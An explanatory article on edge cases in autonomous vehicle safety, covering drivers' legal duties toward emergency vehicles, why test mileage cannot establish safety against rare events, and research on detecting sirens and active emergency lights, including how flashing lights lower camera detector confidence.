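# Edge cases in autonomous vehicle safety: emergency vehicles and other rare road events

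## What an edge case is and what drivers owe an emergency vehicle

A driverless taxi approaches an intersection on a green light. A fire engine with its siren on is coming down the cross street, on the wrong side of the road because stopped cars fill its own lane. Most human drivers would hear the siren, ignore the green light and pull over. The taxi's software has to make the same decision, possibly without any earlier example of this arrangement of lights, lanes and vehicles.

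Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. An automated driving system (ADS), the combined hardware and software, does all the driving, and no one sits at the wheel ready to take over. Robotaxis handle ordinary traffic well, but they have blocked ambulances and driven onto closed roads. In 2023, a robotaxi run by the company Cruise collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, at the edge of the city's poor Tenderloin district (Koopman, 2024). Developers have often called such events edge cases, but in July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, told them that emergency scenes are not edge cases.

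### Edge cases, corner cases and the long tail

Later surveys build on the definition in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019), which describes an edge case as a situation that occurs only occasionally but "still needs specific design attention" for the vehicle to handle it safely. Koopman and his colleagues measure rarity across a whole fleet rather than a single car. An edge case will come up often enough in full deployment to be a problem, but the designers did not include it in their requirements. It therefore stops being an edge case once engineers have identified and handled it.

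*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no unified definition of an edge case and no numerical threshold for "rare", partly because the threshold depends on the system and on where it drives. The definition it adopts adds novelty, so electric scooters could count as an edge case when they first appeared on the streets. It also leaves out the condition that the designers missed the situation. This matters when a company uses the term after an incident. Under the 2019 wording, a company that calls an approaching ambulance an edge case is admitting that it had not designed for one, whereas under the survey's wording it may have designed for one and failed.

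A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each normal on their own. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They do not count such a combination as an edge case if the system copes with it without special design work. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that many researchers treat the two terms as synonyms.

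The long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together happen often. It is named after the thin, drawn-out end of a statistical distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. The car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average, even though no single kind looks urgent. Fixing 100 kinds removes one percent of the problem. There are so many kinds because ordinary features combine. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the number of corner cases grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features that are each present or absent allow more than a million combinations.

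People who argue about whether an incident was rare are often using different measures, one of which is frequency per mile. An event that happens once in a million miles would happen, on average, about once a century to someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and about once a week to a fleet that covers a million miles a week.

Another is frequency in the training data, the recorded examples from which much of the software learns. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that this is the useful measure for safety, and that a situation the data under-represent is an edge case for that system, however common it is on the street. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Very rare events will be missing even from large samples.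 Koopman compares them to Powerball grand prizes. Someone who studies a million tickets to learn the payouts will almost certainly not see a grand prize, since the odds are about 1 in 292 million.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) turns this idea into a formal definition, under which a case stops being a corner case once its data enter the training set. The definition lets researchers test clearly whether a case is new, but it is a poor test of safety because a vehicle can still mishandle a situation after training on it. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix the behaviour.

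Finally, a situation may combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. In Koopman's example, a car meets a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and the person is a pedestrian resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The fire engine on the cross street poses the same problem. A system trained in a city has presumably learned from many fire engines, green lights and vehicles in the wrong lane, but perhaps never from all of them at once. So a street fire can be an everyday event in a large city and still fall outside what a particular system has learned.

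### How an automated driving system drives

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, rules that the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, defines the driving task that an ADS takes over. The task includes steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

Engineers commonly divide this work into stages. The first is sensing, with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and, on some vehicles, microphones. Perception software converts the sensors' output into a picture of the surroundings, with a label, position and speed for each object. Prediction software estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software carries them out through the steering,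 motor and brakes. Many systems also use a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals.

For the taxi at the green light, perception has to identify an emergency vehicle on a call, not just a large truck. Prediction has to allow for a vehicle that stays in the wrong lane and enters the intersection against a red light. Planning has to prioritize the duty to yield over the green light and then find somewhere to pull over. An error at any one stage can cause a collision or a blockage. The map can indicate whether a stop sign is permanent, but it is little help here because it will not show a street that a fire crew closed five minutes ago.

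Some developers train one large network "end to end", from sensor input to driving action, instead of building separate stages. Koopman thinks this makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve but suspects it also makes bad behaviour harder to remove, because engineers have to work out what additional data would change it.

When the software cannot determine what to do, it can send a request to a remote assistant. The California rules distinguish this person, who supplies information or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time. Koopman regards remote assistance as essential to current robotaxis, but says it depends on the system detecting that it needs help and on the assistant understanding the scene and having the time and means to resolve it. Detecting the need for help is difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar input.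 Assistants also make mistakes that the vehicle cannot correct. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds, and by then a fire engine at full speed will have reached the intersection. There is no common standard for the job, and an investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that companies' policies and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to drive. A developer can exclude snow or freeways, but fires and ambulance calls are much harder to exclude because they can occur on any street at any hour.

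If the vehicle leaves its ODD, or a fault prevents it from driving reliably, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition. The California rules define this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats the term as ambiguous and explains it as, in essence, where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. A car stopped across an ambulance's path could meet the California definition just as a car at the kerb of a quiet street could, because the definition mentions only crashes. The same rules require the safety case, the manufacturer's structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, to also cover the risk of "exacerbating injury", a phrase that seems wide enough to include a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

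### What the law requires of any driver

California's Vehicle Code is a useful example because several of the best-known robotaxi incidents happened in San Francisco. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21806*, when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and a red light showing, other drivers must yield, go immediately to the right-hand edge of the road, "clear of any intersection", and stay stopped until it has passed, unless a traffic officer directs otherwise. According to the California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook*, a driver already in an intersection should continue through it, then pull to the right and stop.

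Drivers have a different duty when an emergency vehicle is parked with its lights flashing. Section 21809, in FindLaw's text of January 2026, requires them to move to a lane not next to the vehicle or, if that is unsafe or impracticable, to slow to a reasonable speed. The California Office of Traffic Safety (2026) announced that from 1 January the duty extends to any stopped vehicle with its hazard lights on. Cones and flares used as warning devices also trigger the duty under the statute.

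The code, as FindLaw prints it, forbids drivers from wilfully disobeying a uniformed peace officer's lawful direction. Section 2801, in Justia's *2012 California Codes* (2012), creates a similar duty toward firefighters who are protecting their colleagues and equipment. The handbook tells drivers to follow such orders even when they conflict with signs, signals or laws.

Until recently, traffic laws were awkward to enforce when a car had no driver to ticket. Under the 2026 rules, police can cite the company for a moving violation (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).

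### Six kinds of encounter

Stopping and waiting when in doubt can be wrong around first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews), though it is often reasonable in ordinary traffic. A designer therefore can't reduce all of these duties to that one instruction. The reasons it can be wrong differ from one kind of encounter to the next.

With an *approaching vehicle*, where a car stops matters as much as whether it stops. A car that stops in the middle of a narrow street when its microphones pick up a siren may block the only gap wide enough for a fire engine. The handbook also tells drivers to avoid stopping inside an intersection. The taxi in the opening example should pull to the right and stop before the intersection, but if it is already halfway across, it should keep going.

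A *parked emergency vehicle* may stay for an hour. The move-over law requires drivers passing it to leave an empty lane between or slow down, but doesn't require them to queue behind it. A robotaxi that waits there for the road to clear holds up the traffic behind it, which may include the next ambulance. It may also take up the space a crew needs to unload a stretcher.

An *active scene* is an area where first responders are working among parked vehicles, cones, flares, hoses or smoke. It often has no clear boundary, so a car can be inside before its software has detected anything unusual. If the car then stops, it is in the responders' way and may be on top of a hose. California's rules let emergency officials declare an "avoidance area" by sending a message to the manufacturer, which then has to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

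Another edge case is manual traffic control, in which a person directs traffic. When an officer waves cars through a red light, a robotaxi that waits for green disobeys the officer and blocks everyone behind it. A robotaxi can also make the opposite error and keep going when police want it to hold back. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to get around police cars performing a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers use their own vehicles to slow or hold the traffic behind them. The car should have held back, and its software had to infer this from the way the police were driving.

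A *blocked station exit* may come with no warning, because when the doors are shut and no siren is sounding, the driveway looks like any other convenient place to let a passenger out. Section 22500, in FindLaw's text, prohibits stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway entrance, with exceptions such as avoiding a conflict with other traffic. Waiting there is a violation even when no engine needs to leave, and it becomes dangerous when the alarm rings and the engine cannot get out.

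A *stop or collision that has already happened* is the hardest kind to reduce to a rule. If a robotaxi reaches its minimal risk condition in a bad place, a firefighter has no driver to ask to move it. Staying there may keep an ambulance from reaching an injured person, but driving off may be worse. Koopman notes that a remote assistant who joins after the event may need to find out whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, and whether anything is under the tires. A live camera view may not show either, so the assistant may have to review the moments before the stop while the crew waits.

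## 2016 to 2018: Why test miles cannot cover rare events

In the mid-2010s, developers tested driverless cars mainly by driving them on public roads, with a trained operator ready to take over. Many people expected that driving enough miles would show whether the cars were safe. Koopman recalls the theory that with enough data a company would capture all the edge cases. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Elon Musk (2016) expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving Teslas to take about 6 billion miles. Tesla's fleet was then collecting data from just over 3 million miles a day, a rate that would have reached that total in about five and a half years.

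That same year, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such a demonstration would need. Google's 55 test vehicles had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. Other researchers had already compared that record with human driving and found it far too short to draw any conclusions about injuries or deaths.

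### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of F that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives Fn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on F is about 3/n.

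A car that has gone 3 million miles without a death could therefore still average one death per million miles, more than 90 times the US rate. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be free of deaths. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

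The rule applies to any unit of exposure, including encounters with emergency vehicles. A robotaxi that has yielded correctly to 300 sirens in a row could still fail at one in 100. Showing that it fails at fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a mistake.

### Measuring the rate and comparing it with people

Demonstrating safety takes the fewest test miles when the cars never crash. Real fleets have crashes, and regulators usually want to know how a car compares with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed to estimate the crash rate of a fleet that has crashes, and to compare a fleet with human drivers. They used the human rates for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

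| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

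The second row is much larger because estimating a rate requires counting events. The random error in a count of x events is about the square root of x, so the relative error shrinks only as the count grows. Estimating the death rate to within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the fleet of 100 cars.

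The number of test miles needed to show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. If they were only 5% better, proving it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock regarded even these figures as optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as fixed and known, when it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

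Researchers still use the calculation. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies it to a target of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles with a safety factor of two, and gets about 844 million failure-free miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. They called for other test methods, pilot studies and regulation that adapts as evidence comes in, but expected some uncertainty to remain. Their arithmetic is hard to fault, but it concerns a single average over all driving. A fleet could meet the target for deaths and still mishandle every street fire it met, because street fires make up so little of its mileage.

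### The heavy tail

Test driving is also meant to improve the car. Developers drove until something went wrong, fixed it and drove on. Koopman called this "drive/fail/fix" in a June 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, and argued that it might never produce an acceptably safe car. It would fail if the long tail is heavy, meaning that much of the risk comes from events too rare to show up in testing.

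Two hypothetical cars begin testing with the same failure rate, one failure every 1,000 miles on average. The first car fails on 1,000 kinds of hazard and meets each kind once per million miles. The second fails on 100,000 kinds and meets each once per 100 million miles. The first time a kind of hazard appears, engineers perfectly fix how the car handles it.

After 10 million miles, the chance that a given hazard on the short list has never appeared is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so engineers have almost certainly fixed all 1,000. For a hazard on the long list, the chance is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Engineers have fixed about 9,500 kinds of hazard in the second car, more than nine times as many as in the first, but it still encounters a new kind about every 1,100 miles.

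Koopman (2018) gave a more extreme version in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise and each occurs once in 100 billion miles, a billion miles of testing exposes about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Engineers can get an early hint of which list they have by logging every surprise, including those they have already fixed, and counting repeats. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in the first million miles, of which about 370 are repeats with the short list but only about five with the long one. A team that rarely sees a repeat still has many problems left to find, however many it has fixed.

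In 2018 nobody had shown that real roads resemble the long list, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from ordinary software. E. Adams studied faults in large IBM systems and found that more than 60% were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. One computer will probably never hit a particular bug of that kind, but a fleet of 5,000 cars running all the time would hit an equally rare bug about once a year.

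Combinations of ordinary circumstances quickly become rare as more circumstances are added. Suppose a taxi detects a siren at one intersection in 2,000, its view of the cross street is blocked at one in ten, the road is wet at one in ten, and one emergency vehicle in 50 approaches on the wrong side of the road. If these were independent, all four would coincide at one intersection in 10 million, or once every 2 million miles at five intersections per mile. Ten million test miles would contain about five examples. If a cyclist were also in the way at one intersection in 20, the same test would probably contain none.

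The circumstances are not fully independent. Rain causes crashes, and crashes bring ambulances, so sirens and wet roads occur together more often than you would get by multiplying their separate probabilities. But each added circumstance still divides the available examples into smaller groups. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) attributes the long-tail problem to this combination of rare dangerous events and a very large number of variables.

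The best objection to this counting is that a car need not learn every combination separately. Software that recognises a siren and yields properly in sunshine may also do so in rain, so one fix may remove thousands of entries from the long list. How many it removes depends on how well the software generalises, which is difficult to know in advance for a learned system. However, the example is optimistic in assuming that every fix works and breaks nothing else.

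In 2018, Koopman argued that a car has to detect when it meets something unfamiliar and stay safe anyway. He now argues that developers have to catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, and that catching all of them was never the real aim. He thinks catching enough is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

The 3/n rule applies to one unchanging car, while drive/fail/fix changes the car continually. If a company drives 100 million clean miles and then retrains its perception software, the count for the new version strictly starts again at zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this view, requiring test evidence to come from the same version of the software. It describes carrying evidence over between versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible, because engineers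 cannot explain the models well enough. With conventional code, an engineer can often show that a change to one function leaves another untouched, but retraining a network to recognise flares may also change how it responds to brake lights.

Most updates leave a car behaving much as it did before, so throwing away all the old evidence seems wasteful. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much of it an assessor can keep in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, considers every probability distribution consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result.

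Before any road testing, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, separately verified safety system backs up the learned software. The assessor would then need 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the RAND formula. With only 10% initial confidence, the assessor would need 476 million.

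If the company then replaces the software after those 69 million miles, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more driving. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, which is more than the original test. The extra miles are needed because the old ones cannot rule out the worst case, in which the old version was superb and the new one is mediocre. The assessor also began with a strong belief about the old version's safety, but for the new version has only a belief about how it compares with the old one. These figures depend heavily on the starting beliefs, and 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a strong assumption about a car that has not yet been on the road.

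Evidence also loses value when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. Assessors often reuse such evidence in full or discard it, and the paper looks for a way to give it partial credit. In its numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. A thousand winter driving scenarios without a failure then count as much as about 120 summer ones, and each additional winter scenario adds less evidence.

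How a company records failures also affects safety assessments. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows the driving software's plan or intervenes. In their example, it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions by intervening needlessly twice and missing danger twice. A log that recorded only "four errors" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

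### Ways to learn from less driving

In April 2016, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are more common. The suggestion was an early reply to RAND, made in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list. Bishop reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which will keep many crashes from becoming fatal. On RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

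That figure requires a million miles without a crash. Google's fleet had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, although seven were too minor to require a report to the state. Once crashes occur, the relevant figures are the 51 million and 65 million miles in the table, which a commercial fleet can cover. Crash counts are therefore a workable measure of everyday safety, but they are a poor measure of conduct around first responders because a robotaxi can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

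Near misses are even more common. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains how to estimate crashes from them without any crash records. Researchers measure the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course. They fit a statistical curve to the smallest values and extend it to zero, which represents a crash. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues have done this with data from autonomous vehicles' sensors on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The extrapolation is reasonable where a crash is a near miss that went slightly further, but much less so where a car fails without warning, for instance by not recognising a fire hose as an obstacle.

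Another reply is to drive more miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, noted that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. Kalra called widespread deployment "the true test" and warned that overly strict standards might prevent it. But other road users bear the risk while the evidence is gathered.

Fleets have since grown, and Waymo alone had passed 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's minimum, but the minimum applies to one version of the software and a record without deaths. In the example above, after 270 million miles the car would have met about 93% of the hazards on the long list and would still meet a new kind about every 15,000 miles. But if there were a million kinds of hazard, each met once per billion miles, about three quarters would still be unseen,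 and the car would meet a new kind about every 1,300 miles.

Simulation lets developers focus on dangerous cases without waiting for them to happen. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposed estimating the probability that a car in normal traffic comes closer to a collision than some safety threshold. Methods of this type generate dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then correct the result for their actual frequency.

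Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared targeted tests with ordinary driving and found that neither is always better at removing faults. Suppose a tester has 10,000 tests, and a targeted plan divides them equally among 100 categories of situation. If a fault appears only with sirens at blind corners, which make up one in 10,000 real situations, the targeted plan would test that category 100 times and ordinary driving about once. If the fault lies in a category that makes up a tenth of all driving, the targeted plan would still test it 100 times, but ordinary driving would test it about 1,000 times.

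Targeted tests also leave part of the risk unmeasured. The overall chance of failure is the chance of failing in each category multiplied by how often that category occurs, added up over all categories. A simulator can help estimate the chance of failing in a category, but how often the category occurs has to be measured on the road, and it changes with roadworks, seasons and new cities. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the proposed ways of cutting test mileage. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them, and no method that could fully replace driving on real roads.

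A simulator must be checked against real driving, and rare events make that difficult too. In an example with invented numbers, Zhao and colleagues compare a car's 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios with its 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. The rates, 3.4% and 2.25%, are close, but the samples are too small to show with 95% confidence that the rates agree to within two percentage points. For near misses, the remedy is to run more tests or improve the simulator. But a small road sample will usually contain no very rare failures, so a simulator that omits them will appear to match it perfectly.

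## 2017 to 2022: Teaching cars to detect and yield to emergency vehicles

Developers can also stage events that rarely occur in test driving. On 28 June 2017, the city of Chandler, Arizona, closed a street and brought out ambulances, fire engines, police cars and police motorcycles. Waymo exposed a handful of self-driving minivans to the lights and sirens, CNN (2017) reported. According to Jalopnik's *Google Didn't Actually Pay City To Use Emergency Vehicles*, the test ran from 5:15 to 9:15 pm so that the sensors could gather data in daylight, at dusk and at night.

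The emergency vehicles followed, passed and led the minivans at various speeds, distances and angles. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) described the result as a library of sights and sounds for training its software. The company said the minivans' new sensors could pick up sirens twice as far away as the previous set could, and that the software was learning to estimate where a siren was coming from. With that estimate, a van might pull over for an ambulance behind it or yield at an intersection to one ahead.

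In 2017, Waymo's test drivers still took over whenever an ambulance came up behind with its lights and siren on, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo Tests Self-Driving Car Responses To Emergency Vehicles In Chandler*. Waymo expected the training to carry over to emergency vehicles its cars had never encountered. An evening on a closed street could supply training examples but not show how well the software would handle a siren echoing between tall buildings or a fire engine hidden behind a bus.

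### Detecting a siren

Software usually begins by turning sound into a spectrogram, an image that shows time along one axis, frequency along the other, and loudness as brightness. John and Dabaja (2026), in *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation*, cut each recording into overlapping windows of about 46 milliseconds and calculate the energy at each frequency in each window. They then group the frequencies into 128 bands on the mel scale, which approximates human hearing. A frequency of f hertz becomes 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels, so the step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers only about 20. Finally, they take the logarithm of the energy, which reduces the difference between a near siren and a distant one.

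Sirens stand out on a spectrogram because their pitch changes in a regular way. A wail rises and falls slowly and appears as a long wave, while a yelp does so several times a second and appears as a tight zigzag. Wind and tyre noise lack such a pattern, but they can drown out a siren. A neural network trained on labelled spectrograms estimates the probability that a new one contains a siren.

John and Dabaja tested their network on 281 video clips, each showing an ambulance, a fire engine, a police car or ordinary road traffic. It correctly labelled 56.2% of clips from sound alone, 51.6% from video alone and 66.6% from both. Combining the two helped most with ambulances, where accuracy rose from 34.4% to 63.9%, but the network identified fire engines less accurately with both than with sound alone.

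A taxi's task is easier in one respect, because it has the same duty to ambulances and fire engines and doesn't need to tell them apart. But even with both sound and video, the network mistook about a third of the ordinary road clips for emergency vehicles. The network was small and trained on only about 2,500 clips, and larger systems should do better. Training data is also scarce more generally. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) notes that sounds such as the siren of a hidden vehicle are largely absent from perception software trained on driving data.

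Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization*, did much better at the simpler task of detecting whether an emergency sound was present. Their system, designed to alert human drivers, detected sirens and horns with 97.5% accuracy in real measurements and 98.86% in simulation. Much of their work went into the microphones. Wind had masked important siren frequencies in their first road recordings, so they put each microphone in a cone-shaped housing, suspended in vibration-absorbing foam.

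Their software analyses the latest four seconds of sound and updates once a second. At that rate, a detector that wrongly reports a siren in one check out of 1,000 will do so about every 17 minutes, and a taxi that pulls over each time will annoy its passengers and may obstruct traffic. Requiring a siren to persist through several checks removes many false alarms but leaves the taxi less time to get out of the way.

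### Working out where the siren is

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a siren reaches the nearer of two microphones first. If the microphones are side by side and 1 metre apart, the delay between them ranges from zero for a siren straight ahead to 2.9 milliseconds for one directly to the side. The delay is (d × sin θ)/343 seconds, where d is the spacing in metres and θ is the angle from straight ahead. At 1 metre spacing, a delay of 1.46 milliseconds therefore corresponds to 30 degrees.

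Recording equipment that takes 48,000 samples a second can measure the delay in steps of about 21 microseconds. An error of one step shifts the estimated direction by 0.4 degrees when the siren is ahead, but by up to 7 degrees when it is to the side. A steady tone is also hard to locate because it repeats. At 1,000 hertz, shifting the signal by one millisecond gives an identical match, so several directions fit the recording equally well. A siren's changing pitch helps rule out the wrong ones.

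Two microphones also cannot tell whether a siren is in front of the taxi or behind it. A siren 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead produces the same delay as a siren 30 degrees to the right of straight behind. The taxi might need to hold at the intersection for the first and pull over for the second. Adding a microphone in front of or behind the pair resolves the ambiguity.

In *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested siren detection on moving cars for Baidu's Apollo project. They mounted two devices on the rear of the roof, each of which had four microphones and cost less than $100. To get accurate labels without following real ambulances, they put a siren on a second car whose navigation system recorded its position to within centimetres. They collected 20 hours of urban driving with the siren on and 10 hours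 with it off, then trained networks to detect the siren and estimate its direction and distance from half a second of sound.

| Distance to the siren | Sirens detected | Mean direction error | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m | 100% | 24° | 5.5 m |
| 20 to 30 m | 99.6% | 14° | 10 m |
| 50 to 60 m | 95.8% | 33° | 8.8 m |
| 70 to 80 m | 97.0% | 50° | 16 m |
| 90 to 100 m | 95.2% | 59° | 34 m |

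The direction error is larger at very short range because the siren can move past the car during the half-second recording, and at long range because the siren is faint against the background noise. Random guessing would give a mean error of 90 degrees, so at 90 metres the system could detect a siren but gave little indication of which street it was on. The detection figures don't account for false alarms because they cover only recordings that contained a siren.

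Later systems locate sounds more precisely. Banchero and colleagues reported an average direction error of 10.3 degrees in real measurements, about twice their error in simulation. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, spread eight microphones over 4.9 metres of a full-size vehicle, so a sound can reach one microphone up to about 14 milliseconds before another. The vehicle's body blocks part of the sound from reaching some microphones, so they calibrated the array by bursting balloons around it and giving less weight to unreliable measurements. The array then tracked a moving source to within a few degrees of the position that lidar measured. *AcousticBEV* (2026) uses 32 microphones to estimate the angle and distance of several nearby vehicles at once, which would help when two fire engines answer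 the same call.

Adding microphones does not remove echoes. If a building blocks the direct path from a cross street, the loudest sound may reach the taxi by bouncing off the opposite façade, and the array will then measure the direction of that wall instead of the source. *An auditory-visual cooperative perception method for honking vehicle localization* (Yuan, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the inaccuracy and short range of traditional methods of locating car horns to such reflections and background noise. Its method combines the sound with camera images, which works only once the vehicle is in view.

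### Recognising active emergency lights

A camera can recognise a fire engine by its shape and colour, but drivers must yield to it only when it is on a call. An engine returning to its station looks almost the same, apart from its lights. In 2022, engineers at the self-driving company Aurora built a detector to tell the two apart. They labelled recordings of about 12,000 vehicles, of which only 3.4% were emergency vehicles. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (Fan, Bidstrup and colleagues, 2022) reports that 80% of those emergency vehicles were police vehicles and 6.6% were ambulances. These percentages imply about 27 ambulances in the whole collection.

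The software crops each tracked vehicle out of the camera image, and a neural network estimates whether its emergency lights are on. All the bulbs were momentarily dark in 8.2% of the frames that showed an active vehicle, so even a perfect network would miss some active vehicles if it judged by a single frame. The software therefore keeps the last 25 results for each vehicle and reports an active emergency vehicle once it has at least six results and more than half are positive.

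This smoothing also removes brief false alarms, which came from brake lights, construction vehicles and reflections of the sun. Requiring half of the frames to be positive, rather than setting no minimum, improved precision (the share of alarms that were correct) by about 10% and reduced the share of active vehicles detected by only 0.5%. A 70% requirement reduced detections by a fifth. Fan and colleagues published only these relative changes, so readers cannot tell from them how often the finished system was right.

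The Aurora system used only the forward camera, so it could not have seen an ambulance approaching from behind. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) presents a system that searches for blue lights all around the car. Its designers point out that crews sometimes drive without a siren, in which case microphones are no help.

### How flashing lights can hide a vehicle

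The lights that help people notice an emergency vehicle can make it harder for a camera system to detect. An object detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, which were off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. They ran four widely used detectors on the footage. With the lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In one pair of frames, it dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

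The effect appeared with cameras from seven driver assistance products and with a smartphone. Flare from the lights changes the colours of the car in the image, and the detector's confidence score rises and falls in time with the flashing. For one set of blue lights, both the light and the score peaked about 1.3 times a second. Feldman and colleagues then tried 14 flash patterns. With red and blue lights, one detector's confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20% of frames, while blue lights alone made little difference. Darkness made the scores less stable. Tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, did not fill the gaps in detection.

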